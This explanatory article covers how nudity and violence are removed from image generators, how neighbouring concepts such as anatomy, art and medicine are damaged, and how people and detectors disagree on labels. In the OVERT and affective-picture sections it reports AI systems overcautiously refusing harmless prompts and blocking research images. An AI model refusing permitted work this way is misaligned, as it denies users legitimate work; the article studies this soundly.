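# Where a harmful concept ends: removing nudity or violence from AI models that also represent anatomy, art, medicine and news

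## How a model holds a concept and how one is removed

Concept erasure means changing a trained AI model so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as nudity or graphic violence, but keeps its other abilities. Most of the research concerns text-to-image models, which make a picture from a written prompt. Developers train these models on images collected from the web. LAION, the dataset behind the public model Stable Diffusion, has about five billion images, and a collection that large mixes pornography with anatomy plates, Renaissance paintings and photographs of surgery. The model learns what a naked body looks like from all of them.

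The target is the concept researchers want to remove. A neighbour is a harmless concept close to the target in meaning or appearance, such as a medical drawing of a torso when the target is nudity. The two are entangled if no edit can change the target without also changing the neighbour, and the neighbour's loss of quality is called collateral damage. Erasure can also remove too little, and the target is said to leak if it reappears under a prompt that implies it without naming it.

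Erasure is one form of machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had not learned something. Other forms usually target a known set of training examples, such as one person's records. Nobody can list the images from which a model learned nudity, so erasure has to work on the concept itself. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) observe in their survey of the methods, *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, that this assumes concepts are at least partly separate from one another inside the model.

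### Activations, features and linear probes

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called an activation, and each later layer turns the previous list into a new one. An activation with *d* numbers is a point, or vector, in a space of *d* dimensions. None of the numbers is labelled "nudity". A feature is a pattern in the activations that tracks some property of the input, and often this pattern is a direction. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more of the property the input has. The projection φᵀ*h*(*x*) measures a feature with direction φ in an activation *h*(*x*). It is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries.

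The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version (all features are directions) from a weak one (some are). Counterexamples have disproved the strong version; for instance, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support, but evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to others. Whether a feature appears linear also depends on how the researcher defines it. In a network trained on games of Othello, a simple classifier distinguished white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but "my stone" from "your stone" with 99%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

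The simple classifier in the Othello example is a linear probe, a tool that *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. The researcher leaves the network unchanged, collects one layer's activations on labelled inputs, and trains a classifier that can only separate them with a flat boundary. If the classifier is accurate on new inputs, the layer holds the property in an easily readable form.

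Nudity and violence pass this test. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to early activations in five image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Z-Image. They fitted each probe with 144 examples of the concept and 256 benign ones. With the threshold set so that the probes wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary benign prompts, they caught an average of 96.5% of the nudity prompts and 92.5% of the violence prompts. The team then adapted the probes with 200 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and tested them on 1,600 more. The adapted probes wrongly flagged 5.3% of these on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

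That result is good for detection, but a probe shows only that the concept can be read from the activations. It does not show that the generator uses the same direction to produce images, or what else would change if an engineer deleted that direction. Interventions come closer to showing these things. In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), probes inside Stable Diffusion detected representations of depth and the main object's outline, and altering those representations changed the finished image. *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) describes a vector that suppresses nudity when added to the activations during generation.

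### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion follows the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An autoencoder learns to compress images into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and to expand the latent back into an image. The rest of the process works on latents because that takes less computation than working on full-size images. In training, the software adds random noise to the latent of a real image, and a denoising network (here a U-Net) learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent and the image's caption.

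Generation runs this in reverse:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. By the count in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the encoder has 123 million parameters and the U-Net about 860 million.
2. The sampler starts from pure noise. At each step, often 50 in all, the U-Net predicts the noise in the current latent and the sampler takes some of it away.
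3. The text enters the U-Net through cross-attention layers, which compute softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)·*V*. Each patch of the image supplies a query (*Q*), and each word supplies a key (*K*) and a value (*V*). The patch compares its query with all the keys and takes a weighted average of the values, so a patch where a face is forming can draw mostly on the word "face".
4. The decoder half of the autoencoder expands the finished latent into an image.

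One more ingredient, classifier-free guidance, matters a great deal for erasure. At every step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt *c* and one without any prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t,t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon(z_t,t)]$$

Here *z*ₜ is the noisy latent at step *t*, and α, typically 7.5 in these experiments, sets how strongly the image follows the prompt. The bracketed term is the model's estimate of what the prompt contributes. If the prompt is "nudity", this term provides a description of nudity without requiring any labelled images.

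Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, two current generators, replace the U-Net with a transformer and predict a velocity (the direction from noise towards image) instead of the noise. In *Haste Makes Waste?*, Ziv and Sharif (2026) point out that most erasure methods were developed on Stable Diffusion 1.x and that their assumptions may not hold for newer models.

### Four places to intervene

To remove a concept, an engineer can filter the training data, train the model further, calculate new weights directly, or change the activations while the model runs. Filtering the data means training the model again, which is expensive.

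Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, adjusting its weights until it no longer responds to the target concept. Many methods specify an anchor concept, which the model should produce instead of the target, and a retain set of benign examples on which its behavior should not change. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) object that fine-tuning today's large models takes a lot of computation and that its objectives usually fit only one type of architecture.

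A closed-form edit skips the training. It treats the cross-attention matrix *W*, which turns text vectors into keys or values, as the unknown in a least-squares problem and solves for it in one go. An early version, TIME, has this solution, as *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) gives it:

$$W = \Big(\sum_i v_i^* c_i^{T} + \lambda W^{old}\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_i c_i^{T} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1}$$

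Each *c*ᵢ is the text vector of a target, *v*ᵢ* is the output the engineer wants for it (normally that of the anchor), and λ controls how strongly the new matrix stays near the old one. With a single target *c*, a line of algebra shows what happens to any other text vector *n*. Its output moves by

$$\frac{c\cdot n}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}\,\big(v^*-W^{old}c\big)$$

The edit therefore moves each word in proportion to how much its vector points the same way as the target's, and a word with a perpendicular vector does not move. This is the simplest mathematical form of entanglement. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) counters it by adding terms for a list of concepts to preserve, which helps the concepts that someone thought to list. Kumar and colleagues report that weak edits of this kind leave traces of the target, strong ones degrade the images, and repeated ones accumulate.

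Methods that act during generation do not change the model's weights. Safe Latent Diffusion steers each denoising step away from unsafe content, and SAeUron switches off selected features that a sparse autoencoder finds. These methods take little compute to apply, but anyone who has the weights can delete the extra code.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which set the pattern for removing concepts by fine-tuning. ESD is now mainly a historical starting point, but many later methods reuse its objective.

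The aim is a new model θ whose images follow the distribution

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The numerator is the probability of image *x* under the original model θ*. The denominator is the original model's implied probability that *x* shows the concept *c*. Dividing by it makes images rarer the more strongly the original model associates them with *c*, and the exponent η sets the strength of this penalty. The formula has no term that exempts a painted Venus or a dermatology photograph, so these also become rarer if they score fairly high on "nudity".

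Nobody can compute these probabilities directly. Taking logarithms and gradients and applying Bayes' rule turns them into noise predictions, which the model does supply. The result is a training loss, a single squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t) - \big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t) - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t))\big]\big\rVert^2$$

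The first term is the edited model's prediction when the prompt is "nudity", and the square bracket is the prediction ESD trains it to make. That target is the original model's prediction with no prompt, minus η times the guidance difference, which is the part that "nudity" contributes. Because guidance normally pushes an image towards the prompt, subtracting this difference trains the model to push the image away from it.

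The software keeps two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training. The copy in training produces a partly denoised image for the prompt "nudity", and the frozen copy makes its two predictions. The software then adjusts the weights of the copy in training to reduce the loss. A thousand such updates are enough, and they need no outside images.

How widely fine-tuning removes a concept depends on which weights it changes. Gandikota and colleagues noticed that cross-attention layers help draw a car when the prompt contains the word "car", while the other layers help whether or not it does. Tuning only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) removes a concept mostly where the prompt names it, which suits removing an artist's style. Tuning the other layers (ESD-u) removes it everywhere, and the team chose this for nudity because prompts often produce nudity without mentioning it. However, erasing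 Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also partly erased the styles of other painters.

On 4,703 prompts from I2P, a set of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, Stable Diffusion 1.4 made 796 images in which a detector found exposed body parts. After ESD-u with η = 1 the count was 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers had trained on filtered data, made 417. The team also asked each nudity-erased model for everyday objects such as golf balls and chain saws, and checked the results with an image classifier:

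| Erasure strength η | Nudity erased | Drop in object accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

The last nine points of erasure lowered accuracy by 27 points on things unrelated to nudity. When the targets were objects, average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the target and from 78.2% to 63.2% on the nine other classes. Some erasures were also shallow. The model with "church" erased mostly left out the crosses and still drew churches.

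Erasure has not become easier with later models. Ziv and Sharif found it markedly less effective on fast versions of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which generate an image in one to four steps. On FLUX Schnell, every earlier method they tried left at least 16.1% of images unsafe, while a method they designed for such models reduced this to 4.6%.

### Scoring an erasure

*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) lists three goals: to remove the target concept, keep neighbouring concepts intact, and preserve the quality of unrelated images. Each goal needs its own measurement.

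To test whether the target concept has been removed, researchers generate images and count how many a detector still flags. NudeNet, the usual detector for nudity, looks only for exposed body parts. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several detectors with the labels of three human annotators. They chose a model that answers questions about images because it was accurate and could also detect violence and horror. The prompts matter as much as the detector, because a model trained to stop drawing horses can omit the horse when prompted with "a horse" but still draw one for "a jockey at the racetrack".

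Researchers mostly measure general quality with two scores, usually computed on captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the distribution of generated images lies from that of real ones (lower is better). CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt (higher is better). Most of what COCO depicts is only weakly related to the erased concept, as *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) points out, so these scores barely reflect damage to concepts close to the erased one.

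After ESD erased nudity at η = 1, FID improved from 14.50 to 13.68 and CLIP score hardly changed, although the same setting had lowered object accuracy by 7%. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that FID may have improved because COCO lacks nudity. Neither score measures whether the model could still draw an anatomical figure.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on neighbouring and unrelated concepts separately. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, AdvUnlearn, a fine-tuning method designed to resist adversarial prompts, kept 99.4% of the original accuracy on unrelated concepts but only 71.5% on neighbouring ones. ESD on FLUX kept 95–99% on unrelated concepts and 36–41% on neighbouring ones. Both models would have passed a benchmark that left out neighbouring concepts. The removed concepts were animals and a castle, so the size of the gap for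 nudity or violence is still unknown.

Damage to neighbours can come from quite different sources, and researchers use "entanglement" for all of them:

- People disagree about which images count as nude or violent, so the target has no agreed edge.
- The target consists of parts, such as skin and a pose, that are harmless on their own.
- The target and something benign keep turning up together in the training data.
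- The network uses the same neurons or directions for both.
- Prompts for the target and prompts for a neighbour produce activations in the same region.

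## What people count as nudity or violence

Erasing nudity from a model first requires deciding which images count as nudity. If people disagree about whether a painting of Venus counts, they will also disagree about whether a model that stops producing such paintings shows successful erasure or unintended damage. A better erasure method won't resolve that disagreement. In practice, researchers adopt a labelling rule. Some rules are based on what is visible in the image, some on its effect on the viewer, and some on why and in what circumstances a person shows it.

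### Visible content, effect and circumstances

Rules about visible content are the easiest to apply. Researchers who use the NudeNet detector choose which exposed body parts count as nudity. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) counts female breasts, male breasts, and the genitalia of either sex. *Beyond Text Prompts* adds buttocks, anus, feet, armpits and belly, and counts any of the nine parts when the detector's confidence is at least 0.6. A shirtless man is therefore nude under both definitions, but a barefoot woman in a T-shirt is nude only under the second.

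Chen and colleagues use the same detector but treat feet, armpits and bellies as ordinary anatomy that erasure should leave alone. They score each method by how much more it suppresses breasts, buttocks and genitalia than those other regions (one method, SalUn, suppressed the other regions more). If a model stops drawing bare feet, their study counts that as damage, while *Beyond Text Prompts* counts it as successful erasure. Comparing nudity scores across papers therefore requires checking which body parts each paper counts as nudity.

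Violence is harder to list. Chen and colleagues collected 25 candidate words and kept five: violence, fight, corpse, weapons and blood. Even blood is ambiguous, because in a scene without a fight it looks more like horror. They also tested how the words overlap in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by steering generation away from one word and counting how many unsafe images disappeared for prompts about the others. Steering away from "violence" removed all the violent images that "violence" prompts had produced and 89% of those from "corpse" prompts, but only 39% of those from "blood" prompts. Steering away from "nudity" removed all the images counted as nude from "seductive" prompts and 60% of those from "genitalia" prompts. The percentages imply only 15 to 20 images per comparison, so the exact figures mean little. Still, steering away from a word clearly doesn't suppress the same set of things that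 a person would list under it.

Rules based on how an image affects viewers cover more than rules based on what it shows. Chen and colleagues define unsafe material as data that, "if viewed directly, might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety", wording taken from a 2021 proposal for documenting datasets. This includes a menacing scene without blood. The word "might" makes the definition too broad, because almost any picture might upset somebody. A leaflet about mammography could easily cause anxiety in a woman waiting for her results, but an image model should still be able to illustrate one.

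To label images, researchers also have to turn the definition into a list of themes, and the list has changed. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, used five themes, including hateful and political images. The team later kept only nudity, violence and horror, arguing that hateful and extremist content depends heavily on context and often has no distinctive look. That choice is sensible for a benchmark, but it limits the benchmark to the harms that are easiest to see.

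Social media platforms usually base their rules on an image's purpose and circumstances. Facebook forbids uncovered female nipples but allows them for health-related purposes such as breast cancer awareness. It also considers whether the person in the picture consented and whether the picture has news value.

Four awkward images show how far the definitions diverge:

| Image | Visible content | Effect on viewers | Purpose and circumstances |
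|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance nude | Nude | Offends some viewers and not others | Acceptable as art |
| Mammography leaflet | Nude | May cause anxiety | Acceptable as medical information |
| Photograph of war victims | Violent, sometimes also nude | Disturbing, often deliberately | News value counts for it, lack of consent against it |
| Film still of a shooting | Violent | Depends partly on whether the viewer knows it is staged | Acceptable as fiction, since nobody was hurt |

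All three definitions would give the same result for hardcore pornography or a bowl of fruit. They differ on anatomy, art, medicine and news, the neighbouring concepts that erasure is supposed to preserve.

### Two photographs that Facebook removed

Content moderators have argued about such images for years. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight captioned photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. Facebook's nudity-detection classifier removed the post. The Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, overturned the removal in *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*.

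Facebook agreed that its rules allowed the post and restored it that December, after the Board had taken the case and the awareness month was over. Everyone in the dispute therefore agreed on the definition. The classifier had flagged visible nipples, but the company's written rule depended on why they were shown. It had also missed the Portuguese words for "breast cancer" at the top left of the picture. The written rules were also inconsistent, because Instagram's guidelines mentioned mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but not cancer awareness.

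Facebook (now Meta) then improved its software for reading text in images. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, in one 30-day period in 2023 the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the old system would have removed. This is an improvement, but it leaves the decision to a person and hasn't ended the problem. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) concerns fifteen more awareness posts that the company had at first taken down as nudity, including drawings of symptoms and pictures of nipple tattoos after a mastectomy.

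The other case is harder because the people involved did disagree. In 2016 Facebook deleted "Napalm Girl", a 1972 Associated Press photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl running from a napalm attack. Espen Egil Hansen, the editor of the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*, protested in an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg (Euronews, *Facebook backs down over napalm girl photo*, 2016). Facebook first defended the deletion, then reversed it on 9 September. In a statement, the company said it would normally presume that an image of a naked child broke its rules, but that it recognised this one's historical importance (Business Insider, *Facebook decides to lift its ban on a controversial Vietnam War photograph*).

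Two former employees told Reuters that Facebook's trainers had used this photograph as an example of what to remove, so its deletion was not a software error. Cooke, Levine and Volz (2016) reported in *Facebook executives feel the heat of content controversies* that the trainers knew about its historical significance but gave three reasons for removing it: the child was naked, she was in distress, and she had not consented to the photograph. Her lack of consent and the photograph's historical importance are both facts about circumstances rather than visible content. The first favored removing the photograph and the second favored keeping it, so considering circumstances did not produce an agreed answer, and Facebook changed its mind about which mattered more.

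Facebook's executives more or less conceded this in *Input From Community and Partners On Our Community Standards* (Kaplan and Osofsky, 2016), where they called newsworthiness "highly subjective" and said a picture of nudity or violence can be acceptable in one country and illegal in another. The company introduced an exception for newsworthy content that October. According to Meta's *Our approach to newsworthy content*, the company applies it rarely, after a review that weighs the public interest against the risk of harm. That kind of review is impossible once an engineer has removed a concept from a model's weights, because the weights are the same for every user and purpose.

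### Whether the pixels can settle it

These disputes suggest a general argument that no detector or internal feature could ever capture the whole distinction:

1. Whether an image is harmful depends partly on facts outside it, such as whether the person consented, whether the wounds are real, and why someone is showing it.
2. Those facts can differ between two images with identical pixels. A couple's intimate photograph has the same pixels after a thief publishes it.
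3. Anything computed from the pixels alone gives the same result for identical pixels.
4. Therefore no such computation can classify every image correctly.

The third premise is true, and the second is hard to deny. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a prompt for a baby asleep in a puddle of red paint, which works as a trick because paint looks like blood. The first premise is debatable. Someone whose only aim is to keep gore away from small children can reject it, since a film still may frighten a child as much as a news photograph. For that purpose, visible content is the right definition and the argument fails. The argument is much stronger for nudity, where the judgement depends mostly on consent and medical purpose.

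The main reply is practical. Medical photographs tend to have plain backgrounds, labels and close framing; pornography has its own poses and lighting. A system that learns these cues could get nearly every case right without knowing any of the outside facts. A little probability makes the disagreement precise. Take an image *x*, and let *p*(*x*) be the share of the occasions on which it appears that are harmful. A detector that sees only *x* does best by always giving the more common answer, and it is then wrong with probability min(*p*(*x*), 1 − *p*(*x*)). Averaged over all images, the lowest error that any detector can reach is

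$$E^{*} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\min(p(x),\,1-p(x))\big]$$

The argument proves that *E*\* is above zero as long as some images appear in both harmful and harmless circumstances, but it doesn't show how far above. If nearly every image is almost always harmful or almost always harmless, *E*\* is tiny and the reply succeeds.

The breast cancer case mostly favours the reply, because the purpose of the post was written on the picture and the classifier failed to read it. Facebook's head of policy, Monika Bickert, told NPR in *With Napalm Girl Facebook Humans Not Algorithms Struggle To Be Editor* (2016) that software could not determine whether a violent photograph mocked its victims or informed the public. That was a fair description of the software of the time. Current models can read captions and recognise famous photographs, so they can use far more of the evidence in an image. But consent usually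 leaves no trace in the picture, and better vision does not help a model detect it.

The news exception matters less for image generators, because a generated picture of a burned child documents no event. Such a picture also intrudes on no one unless it shows a real person. The reasons for allowing images in art and medicine still apply in full. A prompt such as "an anatomy textbook plate" also gives information about purpose that a bare torso does not, although users can lie. Overall, the reply looks strong for most generated images and weakest for realistic nudes of identifiable people.

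### How human labels compare with detectors

If visible cues are good enough in practice, people should mostly agree on labels and detectors should mostly match them. In the largest test of this, Chen and colleagues generated 8,015 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four collections of prompts that tend to give unsafe results. Three experts labelled every image for nudity, violence and horror. By majority vote, they marked 16.0% of the images as nude, 11.0% as violent and 21.5% as horror. Some images fell under more than one theme, and 42.3% fell under at least one.

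The wording of a prompt predicted these labels poorly. An automatic text scorer rated every prompt in a collection from the message board 4chan as highly toxic, but only 23% of the resulting images were unsafe. Many of those prompts expressed opinions and described nothing that a model could draw. In a small collection built from templates, about half the prompts scored as harmless, but 76% of the images were unsafe.

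The team then compared NudeNet and three other detectors with the human labels:

- CLIP compares the image with a short description of each theme and picks the closest match.
- MHSC puts a small trained classifier for each theme on top of CLIP's image encoder.
- VQA puts a yes-or-no question to a model that answers questions about pictures ("Does this figure show…?") and flags the image if the probability of "yes" is above one half.

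VQA matched the annotators best overall. NudeNet agreed with them about nudity on 81.8% of images. But the annotators marked only 16% of images as nude in the final version of the study, and 19% as sexually explicit in the earlier one, so a detector that never reported nudity would have agreed with them on 81 to 84% of images.

The same caution applies to violence. CLIP was right on 90.7% of images but found only 35.0% of the violent ones, which is possible because most of the images contained no violence. Recall, the share of truly positive images that a detector finds, is the more informative number here. The results for horror show this well (the last row is a calculation from the share of horror images in the two versions):

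| Detector | Accuracy on horror | Recall on horror |
|---|---|---|
| VQA | 89.3% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 74.6% | 48.2% |
| MHSC | 73.6% | 16.0% |
| A detector that never flags anything | 71–78% | 0% |

An erasure experiment that used MHSC would have missed about five of every six horror images, which might have made a method that did very little look excellent. Chen and colleagues found that detectors' labels differed most from people's on abstract or artistic images, and that VQA tended to label a picture disturbing when the faces in it were unclear. Errors on artistic images are a particular problem because researchers most need the detector there, to distinguish a nude in a painting from the content they want to erase.

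*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Five students labelled generated images as nude or not nude, 2,000 for each of ten erasure methods, and their labels agreed with the automatic detectors about which methods left the least nudity. This is decent support for using detectors to compare methods, but weaker support for any individual label, since a detector can mislabel many images and still rank the methods correctly. The images also came from prompts chosen to produce nudity, so the test included few leaflets or oil paintings, if any.

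### How much people disagree

Three experts label each image by majority vote, so the final labels don't show how often the experts split two to one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that annotators' openness varies, especially about sexual images, and recommend detectors with an adjustable boundary.

Psychologists have better data on the effect of images, because they ask many people about each one. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) worked with three collections of photographs and generated pictures that psychologists use to provoke emotions. Roughly 40 to 70 people rated each image. To check the reliability of the ratings, the researchers estimated how well the averages from two halves of the raters would match. In the oldest collection, the International Affective Picture System, the correlation was 0.97 for disgust and 0.95 for fear. For arousal, meaning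 how stirred up a person feels, it was 0.85 in that collection and 0.69 in the generated pictures.

These are correlations between averages, and averaging hides a lot of individual variation. A standard formula, Spearman–Brown, works back from the correlation *r* between two groups of *k* raters to the correlation ρ between two single raters:

$$\rho = \frac{r}{k-(k-1)\,r}$$

With 30 raters in each half, a split-half reliability of 0.97 for disgust corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52 between two individual raters, and 0.85 for arousal corresponds to about 0.16. A rule such as "would disgust the average viewer" can therefore be quite stable if enough people rate each image, but three annotators are few for such a rule, because two individuals often differ about the same picture. Agreement is probably higher on labels for violence, where the annotator only has to recognise what is there.

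Disagreement between groups matters more than disagreement between individuals, because adding people from the same group to a panel would not reveal how other groups differ. Three experts and five students can't show how nurses would label a surgical photograph, or how labels from Brazil would differ from labels from Norway. Moderation rulings indicate that this problem arises in practice. The Oversight Board (2025) decided four adult nudity cases involving Namibia, Brazil, Germany and Mexico, and overturned Meta in three. Adjusting a model to the viewer so far looks difficult too. When Nowicki and colleagues gave two models a rater's age, gender and country, the models generally predicted that person's ratings slightly less well. The team regards this study as a pilot, and it covered only two models and one collection.

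### Where commercial systems draw the line

Companies that run image models have to pick a boundary whether or not people agree on one, and their refusals show roughly where it is. OVERT, a test of excessive refusals by Cheng and colleagues, contains 4,600 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in nine categories that include sexual content and violence. One is a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft. FLUX1.1-Pro and DALL-E 3 refused it, while Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 accepted it.

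Most of the prompts began as harmless questions that language models tend to refuse, which Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote as requests for images. The existing questions about violence were too mild, so Gemini wrote new ones. It then filtered out anything harmful. People checked 100 prompts per category and agreed with more than 92% of Gemini's "harmless" labels in every category. The team then ran each prompt eight times through another model, Chameleon-7B, and kept those it refused often enough. A matching set of 1,785 harmful prompts tests whether a system refuses what it should.

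The systems that responded most safely to harmful prompts also tended to refuse harmless ones most often, with a rank correlation of 0.898. This would fit if each system in effect scores requests on a single scale of riskiness and the systems differ mainly in their cut-offs, because a stricter cut-off blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which the team ran with an external image checker, refused almost nothing. Rewriting the prompts reduced refusals but often changed what the user had requested.

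The OVERT team selected prompts near the boundary, so its refusal rates don't measure how often ordinary users are refused. The differences between systems are more informative. On harmless prompts about individuals' privacy, DALL-E 3 refused 7.5% through its programming interface and 88% through the ChatGPT website. The underlying image model was nominally the same, so most of that gap presumably came from the software around it. Cheng and colleagues accept that no universal definition of a harmful prompt exists. They count a prompt as harmless if the result should suit a general audience, so a request for an explicit surgical photograph might not qualify.

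Nowicki and colleagues encountered a different kind of refusal when they tested whether models that analyse pictures can predict people's emotional reactions to them. Some models refused to analyse some of the pictures. In October 2025, GPT-4.1 blocked 34 of 692 pictures from the International Affective Picture System, and all 34 showed nudity or erotic scenes. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 88 of 1,676 pictures across the study's three collections, including sexual images, accident victims, corpses, a bloodied child, flayed carcasses and predators eating their prey.

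A picture of a lion eating a zebra shows blood and torn flesh, as a violent image might, but no person harming anyone. A filter that blocks it, or blocks pictures of accident victims in a research collection, is responding to visible content. When Nowicki and colleagues tested newer models in March 2026, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash blocked none of the pictures, including the nudes. They take this as a sign of less restrictive policies, and warn that unexplained filter changes make research on these models hard to reproduce.

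## Concepts made of harmless parts

To draw a nude, a model must combine a person, skin, a pose and an absence of clothing. It needs the same person, skin and pose to draw swimmers, patients and marble statues. A target is entangled by composition if it combines parts that each also belong in benign images. This entanglement would remain a problem even if everyone agreed on how to label the images.

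Violence works the same way. Take four parts: people, a weapon or blade, blood, and a struggle. Most of their combinations are ordinary scenes.

| Parts present | Typical scene |
|---|---|
| People, blood | Blood donation |
| People, blade, blood | Surgery |
| People, struggle | Judo match |
| People, weapon, struggle | Fencing bout |
| People, struggle, blood | Boxer with a cut eyebrow |
| People, weapon, struggle, blood | Stabbing |

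Four parts that can each be present or absent make 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Removing only the full combination affects one of the 16, while removing blood affects all eight that contain it, seven of which are not the target. Real images aren't spread evenly across the 16 combinations, but the counts illustrate how much more an edit can remove when it targets a part instead of the full combination. A model that can't draw blood can't illustrate an operation, one that can't draw struggle can't show wrestling or rugby, and one that can't draw bare skin can't produce an anatomy plate or a picture of a rash.

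Nudity poses an extra difficulty because one of its parts is the absence of clothes. A method can suppress skin or people, but it can correct missing clothes only by adding clothes or removing the body. People do sometimes vanish from images when engineers suppress nudity features. Keeping nudes out of the training data is not a complete solution either, since a model may combine parts it learned separately.

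### What erasure does to feet and bellies

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the rest of the body disappears along with nudity. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 13 methods (counting different strengths and variants separately) and used NudeNet to count exposed body parts before and after. The erasure proportion (EP) is the share of detections that a method removes:

$$EP = \frac{N_{\text{original}} - N}{N_{\text{original}}}$$

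They calculated this for two groups of body parts and subtracted one from the other to get the Genital Ratio Difference:

$$GRD = EP_{\text{genital}} - EP_{\text{other}}$$

The genital group also includes breasts and buttocks. A GRD of 12% means the share of feet, armpits and bellies still visible after erasure is 12 percentage points higher than the share of breasts, buttocks and genitalia.

| Method | How it works | GRD |
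|---|---|---|
| SLD-Medium | Steers each denoising step away from unsafe content | 12.03% |
| ESD-x | Fine-tunes the cross-attention layers | 10.33% |
| AdvUnlearn | Fine-tunes the text encoder against adversarial prompts | 10.10% |
| AC | Fine-tunes towards safe images of a replacement | 8.14% |
| SPM | Adds small adapters that act less on distant prompts | 6.19% |
| SLD-Strong | As SLD-Medium, with more force | 5.98% |
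| SelfD | Learns an "anti-target" vector from safe images | 5.35% |
| Negative prompt | Uses the target words as negative guidance | 5.31% |
| SLD-Max | As SLD-Strong, with more force | 3.81% |
| MACE | Locates the target in unsafe images with masks and suppresses it | 3.46% |
| UCE | Solves for new cross-attention weights | 3.41% |
| ESD-u | Fine-tunes the layers outside cross-attention | −0.30% |
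| SalUn | Finds nudity-sensitive weights with unsafe images and retrains them | −6.38% |

Even the best method spared feet and bellies only slightly. Part of the reason is strength. On the I2P prompts, the three settings of SLD removed 67%, 91% and 97% of nude images, and GRD fell as removal rose. A method that removes everything scores zero, as does a method that removes nothing, so SPM, which removed only about 8%, had little chance of a high score. But strength can't be the whole explanation. ESD-u removed 64% of nude images, about as many as SLD-Medium, and its GRD was twelve points lower. (Another detector supplied these percentages, so the comparison is rough.)

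SalUn removed feet, armpits and bellies more thoroughly than breasts and genitalia. Chen and colleagues say this is because SalUn learns what nudity is from unsafe images, and so came to associate the entire human body with it. This is plausible, because these images show the body parts together and nothing marks which part is the problem. MACE also learns from unsafe images, but it uses masks that mark the relevant regions, and its score stayed positive. However, Chen and colleagues inferred the cause from the scores and did not look for the association inside the model.

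A low GRD doesn't always mean damage. If a method dressed everyone in overalls, exposed bellies and armpits would disappear along with exposed breasts, and GRD would be close to zero, but the model might still draw a good foot when asked for one. Negative scores are harder to explain this way, because ordinary clothes cover breasts more reliably than feet or armpits. A better test would be to prompt the edited models for bare feet, backs and bellies in harmless settings, such as a physiotherapy leaflet.

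### Violence has several forms and horror has no fixed parts

Unlike nudity, which is close to a single combination of parts, violence is a set of alternative combinations. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, distinguish bloodshed, gunfights and riots, which have few visual parts in common. In their examples, two earlier methods removed bloodshed from the images but left gunfights and riots. A specification of violence therefore has to list every combination, because the model can still draw any that an engineer leaves out.

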